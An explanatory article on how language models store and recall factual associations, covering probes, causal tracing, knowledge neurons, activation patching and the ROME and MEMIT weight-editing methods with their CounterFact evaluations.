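# Factual beliefs in language models and the evidence from editing and probing

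## What it means for a language model to hold a fact

A large language model is a program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which can answer questions about geography or sport from what they learned in training, without looking anything up. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, want to know what form this factual knowledge takes and whether anyone can change it. Their motive is partly practical, since models repeat errors and outdated information, and retraining a large model to correct a few facts is expensive.

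A language model may complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" only as a stock phrase, because the words occur together so often in ordinary text, much as it would complete "happy birthday to" with "you". Saying that the model holds the fact involves three further claims. The first is that training has left something in the network that links France to Paris as its capital. The second is that this same stored item affects many different answers. For example, when asked for directions from Brussels to the French capital, the model gives a route ending in Paris, although the request never names the city. The third is that the model treats "Paris is the capital of France" as true, and not merely as something people write.

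Some of these claims could be true of a model while others are false. The model might store the link but use it only when the wording resembles the sentences it learned from. Or it might use the link consistently without treating it as true. For example, a model can answer many questions about Sherlock Holmes's address in Baker Street, even though Holmes is fictional. Later sections examine storage, then shared use, then truth.

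The philosophy paper *Are language models rational?* (2024) also uses the France example. It argues that a model's correct answer doesn't establish that the model knows or believes it. A person can learn the capital of France from a model simply because the information is somewhere in its internal states, and those states need not be states of knowledge or belief. People can learn the capital from a printed atlas in the same way.

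*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase and colleagues, 2021), published at a conference in 2023 as *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, was an early attempt to detect and update beliefs in models. The 2021 paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's very undemanding notion of belief, under which even a thermostat has beliefs because it has an informational state separate from any motive. The models tested had only about 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and showed limited consistency between related factual beliefs. Their small size may partly explain the inconsistency. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that a single inferred degree of belief predicts a model's answers better as models become more capable. What a stored fact needs to count as a belief is partly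 a philosophical question, which has its own section.

### Facts as triples

Experiments on storage need a definition of "fact" narrow enough to test. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) write each fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object. The example above becomes (France, capital, Paris). To check whether a model has stored a link of this form, called a factual association, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and see whether the model continues with the object.

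Most of the experiments in the following sections use this format. *Locating and Editing* (NeurIPS 2022) introduced a method for rewriting one association at a time. Its sequel, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022; published at ICLR 2023), extended editing to thousands of associations. In *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied a single relation, the sport that an athlete plays, and tried to work out how the network looks it up.

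Triples suit the kind of fact found in an encyclopedia's sidebar. They represent general or conditional knowledge poorly ("water expands when it freezes"), and results about capitals and athletes may not apply to it. *Mass-Editing Memory* also acknowledges that a model's responses depend on the exact phrasing of the prompt. One failed completion is therefore poor evidence that the association is missing.

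### How a transformer arrives at "Paris"

The language models these papers study are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write longer text, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how a language model learns to predict the next token. Training gives the model the beginning of an existing text and adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They point out that this phase puts no direct pressure on the model to represent the world or to be truthful, only to find plausible continuations. Experiments are needed to establish whether anything like a stored fact forms in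 the process.

Inside the model, each token position has a vector, which is a long list of numbers (12,288 of them in GPT-3). At the start the vector encodes only the token itself and its place in the sequence. It then passes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Interpretability researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they usually credit the picture of it as a shared channel, which all parts of the network read from and write to, to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If hₗ stands for the residual stream at one position after layer l, then

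hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

where aₗ is the output of the layer's attention and mₗ the output of its MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron). The final vector is thus the starting vector plus everything the layers have added, and the model reads its prediction from the final vector at the last position. Because the whole thing is a sum, a researcher can ask what any single component contributed.

Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much to draw on that token and each earlier one, then mixes in their information accordingly. It doesn't use later tokens. The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function (a common one sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

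In the France prompt, the model has to produce "Paris" at the last position, where the token is "is", while "France" is one position earlier. An MLP layer at "is" has no access to "France" until attention has moved information from that position. The model could therefore look up the capital at "France" and move the result to "is", or move the country's identity to "is" and look up the capital there. The architecture doesn't determine which it does, and researchers developed causal tracing, the subject of the next section, to find out. The details of storage remain unresolved. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, credit earlier work with identifying a crucial role for MLPs but describe the mechanisms as unclear.

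Researchers can look for a fact in a model's weights or in its activations. The weights are the numbers in the model's matrices. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. The activations are the vectors the model computes while it processes a particular text. If a prompt begins with a story in which Lyon is the capital of France, the model may well go on to write "Lyon", but only its activations have changed, and in a fresh conversation it will answer "Paris" again. A fact that persists across conversations without being supplied in the prompt has to come from the weights.

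Meng and colleagues overwrite activations, which affects a single run of the model and helps to show where information flows. They also change weights, which affects every later run and so lets them test whether one altered item shows up in many different answers.

### Knowing and saying

Meng and colleagues state the central distinction on the project page for *Locating and Editing*: "Knowing differs from saying." A model can learn to produce a sentence by rote, but they hold that knowledge of a fact carries over to other contexts. They propose two tests to run after a fact in the model has been edited, and their running example is an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome.

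Generalization tests whether the change holds under new wordings and in new contexts. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also send a visitor to Rome to see it. A model that only repeats the new sentence fails this test. Specificity tests whether the edit leaves other facts unchanged. The edit fails if the model also moves other tourist attractions to Rome or answers "Rome" to every question.

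A false claim can test a model's knowledge better than a true one. The training text has probably stated that Paris is the capital of France in thousands of ways, so a model could answer consistently across many wordings just by having memorized many of those sentences separately. Almost nobody has written that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If a researcher inserts that claim through one sentence, and the model then gives answers consistent with it in wordings it was never trained on, separate memorization is no longer a good explanation. For this reason, Meng and colleagues built their test set, CounterFact, from thousands of such counterfactuals.

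Edits to the model GPT-2 XL show this distinction. When researchers edited an MLP layer, the model produced the new statement and also responded correctly to paraphrases. When they edited the attention mechanism near the end of the computation, the model often produced the new statement and other facts stayed reasonably intact, but it failed completely on the paraphrases. Someone who tested only the original sentence could have concluded that both edits changed what the model knew.

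Passing a test on paraphrases still shows only fairly limited generalization. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower can be found in" are similar prompts, and a route description is less similar to either. Generalization is a matter of degree, so passing the easy cases leaves the claim of shared use largely untested.

A model might also know more than it expresses in its outputs. *Inside-Out* (2025) calls this hidden knowledge and defines it as the existence of a function of the model's internal states that ranks candidate answers more accurately than any function of its outward behavior. Across three models, internal scores revealed more knowledge than any external measure, by a relative average of 40%. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) disputes this, answering "Mostly Not" in its full title. Testing for hidden knowledge requires some way to read information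 from a model without relying on its outputs.

### Linear probes

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. To train a probe to predict whether an athlete plays basketball, for example, a researcher runs the model on many athletes' names, records the residual stream at the end of each name, labels each recording 1 for basketball and 0 for anything else, and fits the probe to those labels. This process does not change the language model.

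A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes a weighted sum of the activations and passes it through the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the d numbers in the activation vector, and p is the probability that the probe gives to "yes". The coefficients w₁ to w_d and the constant b are part of the probe, not the language model. Fitting the probe means choosing them to make its errors on the labeled examples small. For example, if h = (2, −1), the coefficients are (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, then the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is about 0.82. For a property with several possible values, such as which of three sports someone plays, the probe has a set of coefficients for each value and converts the sums into probabilities.

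Researchers prefer simple probes because a powerful one may learn the task itself instead of detecting what the model has encoded. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a check by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, who trained probes on random labels that could be learned only by memorizing. Nonlinear probes often did well even on these, so their high accuracy on real labels is weaker evidence about the model. Linear probes tended to show a wider gap between their accuracy on real labels and on random ones.

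Even a clean result with a linear probe shows only that a weighted sum can extract the information from the model's activations, not that the model uses it. Belinkov attributes this limit to training the model and the probe in separate steps, with the model's original task playing no part in the second. Belinkov and two co-authors tested this by building training data in which every example had the same value for some property, so that the property could not help a model with its task. A probe could still learn to predict the property from the model's representations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can happen because activations may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. A probe might therefore find "Paris" in the activations for a prompt about France even if "Paris" has no effect on what the model goes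 on to write.

To show use, a researcher has to intervene. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, give a clear example, though it comes from a board game and not from facts about the world. They studied a small transformer whose only training data were lists of moves in Othello, with no board and no rules. Earlier researchers had tried to read the color of each square from its activations. Their linear probes reached about 75% accuracy, against more than 98% for nonlinear ones, and they concluded that the model encoded the board in a nonlinear way. Nanda and colleagues changed the question from "black or white?" to "mine or yours?", relative to the player about to move, and a linear probe then reached 99.6%. (So a probe's failure is weak evidence of absence, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong property.)

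They then used the probe's coefficients as a direction. By adding this direction to the residual stream at each layer, they could in effect flip a disc from one player to the other, and they checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 2.7 errors per position without the intervention and 0.1 with it, which shows that the model was using what the probe had found. The model may also have had some other way of finding legal moves, because in the second half of the game the correct moves often became readable at an earlier layer than the complete board did.

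## Tracing where a fact is recalled

Meng and colleagues use causal tracing to test whether a model recalls a fact at the subject or at the end of the prompt. They corrupt the input so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore internal states one at a time to see which ones bring the answer back.

Their example is the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct continuation is "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the residual stream at every position after every layer.

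The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of the tokens in "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. The model loses much of the information about which landmark the sentence is about, so it will probably give a wrong answer.

The restoration run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but at one position and one layer, the researchers replace the damaged state with the one saved from the clean run. The model then computes everything afterwards as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that single state carried enough information about the Space Needle to recover the answer. The researchers repeat this for every position and layer. The prompt has seven tokens, because GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so mapping this fact in a 48-layer model takes 336 restorations.

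### Total and indirect effects

Write P(o) for the probability of the correct object o in the clean run, P\*(o) for its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*ₕ(o) for its probability when the researchers restore state h. Then

total effect = P(o) − P\*(o)

indirect effect of h = P\*ₕ(o) − P\*(o)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.80 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.70. If restoring the state at "le" in layer 15 raises the probability to 0.45, that state's indirect effect is 0.35, half of the total. If restoring the state at "in" raises it only to 0.12, that state's indirect effect is 0.02. Indirect effects don't have to add up to the total effect, since several states along one route can carry the same information.

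Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from about 27% to about 8.5%, an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points. States in the late layers at the last token had strong effects, which is unsurprising because the prediction is computed from them. The new finding was a second site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. Restoring the state there in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

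Meng and colleagues then restored only what the MLP layers or the attention had added to the residual stream, in blocks of ten adjacent layers because single contributions had almost no effect. At the last subject token, MLP contributions brought back up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt. Some facts don't fit these averages. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and restoring states at "Electric" did little.

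A clean state at "le" would help even if it contained only the landmark's identity, because later layers could still look up the city. Restoring an early state at "le" also changes the outputs of the MLP layers above it at the same position, because they receive a cleaner input. To test whether these changes matter, Meng and colleagues froze those outputs at their values from the corrupted run and repeated the restorations. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while clean states from higher layers helped about as much as before. Freezing the attention outputs did not produce this difference between low and high layers. This suggests that low-layer states lead to "Seattle" only after the middle MLP layers process them, and that higher-layer states already contain the results of that processing.

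From this they proposed the localized factual association hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, middle MLP layers at the subject's last token receive a vector that encodes the subject and output vectors that encode its properties. These outputs add up in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

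The role of attention has some independent support. *Factual Association*, a set of course notes by Kowshik and Feucht (2024), describes a 2023 study in which Mor Geva and three co-authors blocked attention between positions. They found that attention in the middle and upper layers was critical for moving information from the subject to the prompt's last token. A later section covers the study's work on how attributes become readable at the subject's last token.

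### MLP layers as key-value memories

The hypothesis builds on an earlier account of what MLP layers do. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed that such a layer (also known as a feed-forward layer) works like a memory with many entries. Leaving out constants, its output for a vector x is

MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ)vₙ

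where f is the nonlinear function, the keys k₁ to kₙ come from the layer's first matrix and the values v₁ to vₙ from its second. Each key is a pattern detector. The more closely x matches kᵢ, the larger the coefficient f(x·kᵢ), and the more of vᵢ the layer adds to the residual stream. Researchers call the unit that computes one such coefficient a neuron. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

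Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model. For each key they collected the 25 passages of training text that activated it most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. In lower layers the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes". In higher layers they more often concerned topics, such as television shows.

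Few of these patterns resemble a fact like (France, capital, Paris). A typical input also activated hundreds of entries in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token differed from that of every individual entry. These results give little reason to expect a single key-value pair to hold a whole fact. Meng and colleagues also treat the layer as a memory, but in their account the whole second matrix is the store and each key is spread over many neurons.

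### Knowledge neurons

A bolder claim is that a handful of neurons express each fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks in text. For a query such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised one neuron's activation in steps from zero to its actual value and added up how sensitive the probability of "Dublin" was to that activation at each step. They did this for every neuron and kept those with high totals across many wordings of the fact.

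This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. The number is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted a threshold until the average fell between two and five. Setting the neurons' activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29%, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Facts with different relations shared almost no neurons.

A 29% reduction would lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, which often leaves the right answer ranked first. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, made this point by applying the same search to grammar. They found one neuron in BERT for singular words like "this" and another for plural words like "these", as narrow a result as any found for facts. But suppressing such neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices. Suppressing the plural neuron also made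 "scattered" less likely, which often appears with plural nouns but isn't grammatically plural.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Their experiment undermines the neuron search as evidence for stored facts, because the search finds equally small sets of neurons for patterns of word use. But MLP layers could still store facts across far more than a handful of neurons. Niu and colleagues also repeated causal tracing and found that many facts don't show a clear division between an early MLP site and a late attention site.

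### How the choice of corruption changes the map

Meng and colleagues got similar maps when they used other noise distributions and when the noise also damaged the token after the subject. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, swapped in a different subject instead of adding noise. (Activation patching is a general name for copying internal states from one run into another.) For example, if the clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", an ordinary sentence whose answer is "Rome". They then restore a clean state and test whether the answer moves back toward "Paris".

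On 145 prompt pairs in GPT-2 XL, adding noise produced a peak at the middle MLP layers two to five times as high as swapping the subject did. With the swap, the clear peak around layer 16 nearly disappeared.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike any in its training, and so disrupts parts of the network unrelated to the missing fact. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which a smaller model completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain attention heads, which are units of attention working in parallel, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. On undamaged sentences, these heads gave "Mary" an attention weight of 0.58. Under noise, they split the weight almost evenly, with 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John". Swapping the names instead preserved the normal pattern, with the roles exchanged.

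They call this evidence tentative and don't dismiss the maps made with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, the swap gave a sharper peak than noise did. A swap may also produce a smaller peak because it removes less information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, for example, keeps the information that the subject is a famous European building, so the restored state only has to supply what distinguishes the two.

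The original maps are also sharp partly because several layers were restored at once. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a block of MLP layers together had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring each layer separately. A peak plotted at a single layer therefore shows the combined effect of a whole block.

The apparent importance of the last subject token also depends partly on the unit of measurement. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token and converts these scores into probabilities with an exponential function. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), most patching effects add up in the logits, so probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold and hide them elsewhere. With noise, Zhang and Nanda found that the effect at the last subject token was 1.74 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when they measured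 probabilities, but 0.77 times when they measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers.

### Storage or transmission

Causal tracing overwrites activations, but a stored fact has to be in the weights. If restoring a state brings back the answer "Seattle", that state and the rest of the prompt together contain enough information to produce it. The state may only be carrying information that another part of the network retrieved. For example, restoring the final state at the last token always brings the answer back completely, but this doesn't show that the network stores its facts there.

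Descriptions of the method often blur this difference. An appendix to *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) introduces causal tracing as a way to identify where a network stores facts, then describes it as showing which parts of a representation are sufficient to retrieve the answer. The experiment shows only sufficiency. To test whether a state is necessary, a researcher has to do the reverse and insert a corrupted state into a clean run. The two tests can give different results when a model has two routes to the same answer, because restoring either route is enough to recover the answer, while damaging only one has little effect.

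The experiment with frozen MLP outputs comes closer to showing where a fact is stored, because it shows that a low-layer state's effect on the answer depends on MLP computation at the subject. But the MLP layers might only be preparing the subject's vector for a lookup elsewhere. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore describe tracing as an estimate of how much information about a fact a state carries. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and many peaked in layers 1–3 or 16–20, well away from the early-to-middle layers where the average effect is strongest. They also found that a fact's trace doesn't predict where an edit to it will work, which the next section discusses.

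### Newer models

The pattern from GPT-2 XL holds for only some later models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. In GPT and Llama models, the effect again peaked in early MLP layers. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers had a larger effect than the MLP layers.

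In these Qwen-based models, however, freezing early attention, as the frozen-MLP experiment did with MLPs, barely reduced the effect of restoration. Choe and colleagues think this method doesn't fully suppress attention, and a more drastic intervention that set the outputs of five adjacent layers to zero did support a major role for attention. Another possible explanation for the small reduction is that other parts of the network compensate when attention is frozen.

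*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a more conservative result for Qwen. It includes traces of Qwen and three other models, two of which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. All four had an early MLP site at the last subject token and a late attention site at the answer. In Qwen, early attention also made a secondary contribution. Early attention may serve partly to gather the pieces of a name at its last token. If so, a large effect there wouldn't mean that attention stores the fact.

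Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They froze the subject's representation at a given layer so that later layers could not change it. On average, further processing of the subject was unnecessary after about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. This agrees with the idea that the decisive processing happens early and at the subject.

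They then looked for a set of layers that still produced the answer when all the other layers were given activations from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates. They kept only layers that could not be removed from the set without losing the answer. Nearly every fact needed several layers, and these were not all consecutive for 33% of facts in Llama and 79% in Qwen. For about 80% of facts in each model, the search also found an alternative set, usually longer and deeper in the network, that produced the same answer.

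Hochman and colleagues call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". Their results count against assigning a fact to one layer and fit better with the part of the original hypothesis in which information accumulates over several layers. The experiment skips whole layers, with attention and MLP together, so it can't show which of the two stores facts. A layer needed to recall a fact may also transform information without storing any. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether the models normally use the alternative routes or whether these are unused remnants of training.

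## Rewriting a stored fact in the weights

To test whether the middle MLP layers store facts, Meng and colleagues edited the weights of one such layer and checked how the model's answers changed. For example, their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), can make GPT-2 XL answer as if the Space Needle were in Paris.

ROME alters only W, the layer's second matrix. At each token, W takes the vector of all the layer's neuron activations as input, and the layer adds W's output to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues call the input a key and the output a value.

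Kowshik and Feucht explain how one matrix can store many pairs of keys and values. Multiplying each value, written as a column, by its key, written as a row, gives a matrix, and the memory is the sum of these matrices. If all keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, multiplying the memory by a key returns exactly its value. A matrix can also store more pairs than there can be keys at right angles, but it then returns the values with some error. The best matrix is then the one with the smallest total squared error.

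### The rank-one update

ROME first computes a key for the subject, written k\*. The input to W at the last token of "The Space Needle" depends partly on the text before the name. Meng and colleagues therefore have the model generate 50 random texts of 2 to 10 tokens, put the subject after each one, and average the input to W at the subject's last token.

The researchers next find v\*, a value that leads the model to answer "Paris". They keep the weights fixed, treat the layer's output at the subject's last token as a free vector, and adjust it by gradient descent, a series of small changes that each lower a loss. One part of the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of "Paris" after the prompt, averaged over the random texts. The other part penalizes changes in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", to discourage solutions that also change what kind of thing the model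 describes the Space Needle as. Meng and colleagues call this unwanted change "essence drift".

The last step writes the pair into the matrix:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between the desired value and the one the layer currently returns. The row vector (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ determines how much of this difference the edit adds to the layer's output for any other key. C is KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys already in use. Nobody can list the keys that the layer learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The edit adds the product of the column vector Λ and this row vector to the weights. That product is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name.

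The formula solves a constrained least-squares problem. Assume that the trained matrix W minimizes the squared error in mapping its existing keys K to their values V, so that WC = VKᵀ. ROME finds the matrix Ŵ with the smallest error on these pairs that also satisfies Ŵk\* = v\* exactly. Adding this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and multiplying by C⁻¹ gives the update. Substituting the result into Ŵk\* = v\* yields Λ. Bau and others had earlier used the same mathematics to edit image generators, for example to put hats on horses.

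### An edit in two dimensions

Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns every key unchanged, and let k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (0, 2). The layer currently returns (1, 0) for k\*, so the difference between v\* and the current output is (−1, 2). The denominator is 1, so Λ = (−1, 2). The update adds a matrix with rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0), which gives a new matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). The new matrix returns (0, 2) for k\*, which equals v\*.

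The key (0, 1) is at right angles to k\*, so its value stays the same. But the key (0.8, 0.6) is similar to k\*, and its value moves from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 2.2), which is 80% of the change made to k\*'s value. If (1, 0) stands for the Space Needle, (0.8, 0.6) might stand for another Seattle landmark, which the edit would partly move to Paris.

C can reduce this spillover. Suppose the layer's existing keys include (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and (0.8, 0.6) nine times. With C computed from these keys, the value for (0.8, 0.6) moves only to about (0.61, 0.98), or 19% of the full change. The value for the rarely used key (0, 1), which did not change before, now moves to about (1.02, −1.04). ROME thus protects the values of common keys, partly by allowing larger changes to those of rare keys. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room to avoid such conflicts.

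### Measuring an edit with CounterFact

An earlier test set checked specificity with a random unrelated fact. Edits are more likely to damage facts about similar subjects, so CounterFact tests those instead. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false statement to insert, two paraphrased prompts, and ten prompts about neighboring subjects for which the original object is correct. For instance, after an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle.

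CounterFact has three main measures. Efficacy is the percentage of edits after which the model, given the original prompt, assigns a higher probability to the new object than to the true one. Generalization is the same percentage for paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity is the percentage of neighboring prompts for which the model still assigns the higher probability to the true object.

Meng and colleagues used 7,500 records to compare ROME with two kinds of fine-tuning (further training). Plain fine-tuning trains one layer on the new statement. The constrained version also limits how much each weight can change.

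| GPT-2 XL | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| ROME | 100 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 100 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |

The unedited model already preferred the false object for about a fifth of the statements, and it got about a fifth of the neighboring prompts wrong. ROME reduced specificity, the accuracy on neighboring prompts, by 2.7 points, and plain fine-tuning reduced it by 37.7. Constrained fine-tuning reduced it less than plain fine-tuning did, but the edited model failed to give the new fact on about half of the paraphrases.

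These percentages count any preference for the new object, however small. Even ROME's edits were noticeably weaker in new wordings. After an edit, the new object was on average 97.9 percentage points more probable than the true object in the original prompt, but 62.7 points more probable in the paraphrases.

Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. After the edit with ROME, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine and had collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy and astrophysics, close to its answer before the edit. After constrained fine-tuning, the model described Curie as developing vaccines in one passage and discovering radium in another. The inserted statement mentioned neither vaccines nor Lister, and Meng and colleagues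 warn that an edited model will guess plausible details that have no basis in evidence.

Fifteen volunteers also compared texts from models edited with ROME to texts from models edited with constrained fine-tuning. They more often rated the ROME texts as consistent with the new fact, but found them somewhat less fluent. A later section covers harder tests than paraphrases, such as asking the model to give a route from Berlin to a relocated landmark, reverse a fact, or draw conclusions in several steps.

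### Thousands of edits at once

Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer (MEMIT), the method that Meng and colleagues developed for inserting thousands of facts together, replaces the exact requirement Ŵk\* = v\* with a compromise: the new matrix should have a small total squared error on the old pairs and the new ones combined. The change to the matrix is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where the columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of R are the differences between the desired values and the current ones, and C₀ summarizes the old keys. A constant, typically 15,000, multiplies C₀ and determines how much weight the old pairs get. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective, with the new fact as a strict constraint in ROME and as a further error to minimize in MEMIT.

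In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ equal to the identity, MEMIT's matrix has rows (0.5, 0) and (1, 1). It maps the key (1, 0) to (0.5, 1), halfway between the key's old value and the desired one. The output for the similar key (0.8, 0.6) also moves only half as far as it does under ROME.

MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), which keeps the change to each one small. For every fact, it finds a residual-stream vector at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this target. That edit affects later layers, so MEMIT recomputes the activations before editing layer 4 to supply a fifth of the remaining difference. Layer 5 supplies a quarter of what then remains, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest.

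After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 for generalization and 73.7 for specificity, which was down from 83.5 before editing. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored about 50 on all three, the same as guessing, since each measure compares two probabilities. Its performance had started to decline at 32 edits. Fine-tuning reached an efficacy of 99.4 but badly damaged the model, whose text became so repetitive that Meng and colleagues called it a complete generation failure.

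*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT as the representative method of its kind.

### Does a successful edit show where the fact was?

Meng and colleagues took ROME's success as evidence of where GPT-2 XL stores facts. They tried editing at many combinations of layer and token, and edits worked best at the subject's last token. Averaged over many facts, generalization peaked at the 18th layer and causal tracing peaked close by.

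Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing for individual facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing that fact should work best in the layers where its own tracing effect is strong. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, edited each one at several layers, and compared the results with the tracing effects at those layers. They mainly measured success by how much the edit raised the probability of the new object, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

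The tracing results had almost no relationship with edit success. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

This may be partly because ROME rarely failed. Its average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one the model already knew. In these experiments the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite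 noise in the subject, which is nearly the same task as causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and training happens to use some of them. Meng and colleagues make a similar conjecture about the middle MLP layers. If this is right, a successful edit shows that a layer can hold an association in a form the rest of the network can use, but not that the original fact was stored there. Tracing still helped with choosing which token to edit, since ROME works best on average at the last token of the subject.

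Later work supports the distinction. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing one fact, the Eiffel Tower's location, under three wordings pointed to three different layers (12, 16 and 20), although ROME has to edit a single layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares average tracing results with average edit success across the layers of two models that fill in masked tokens. The correlation was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other, where edits still worked well in layers with weak tracing effects. The 0.98 correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because tracing results and edit success can correlate on average even when they don't for individual facts.

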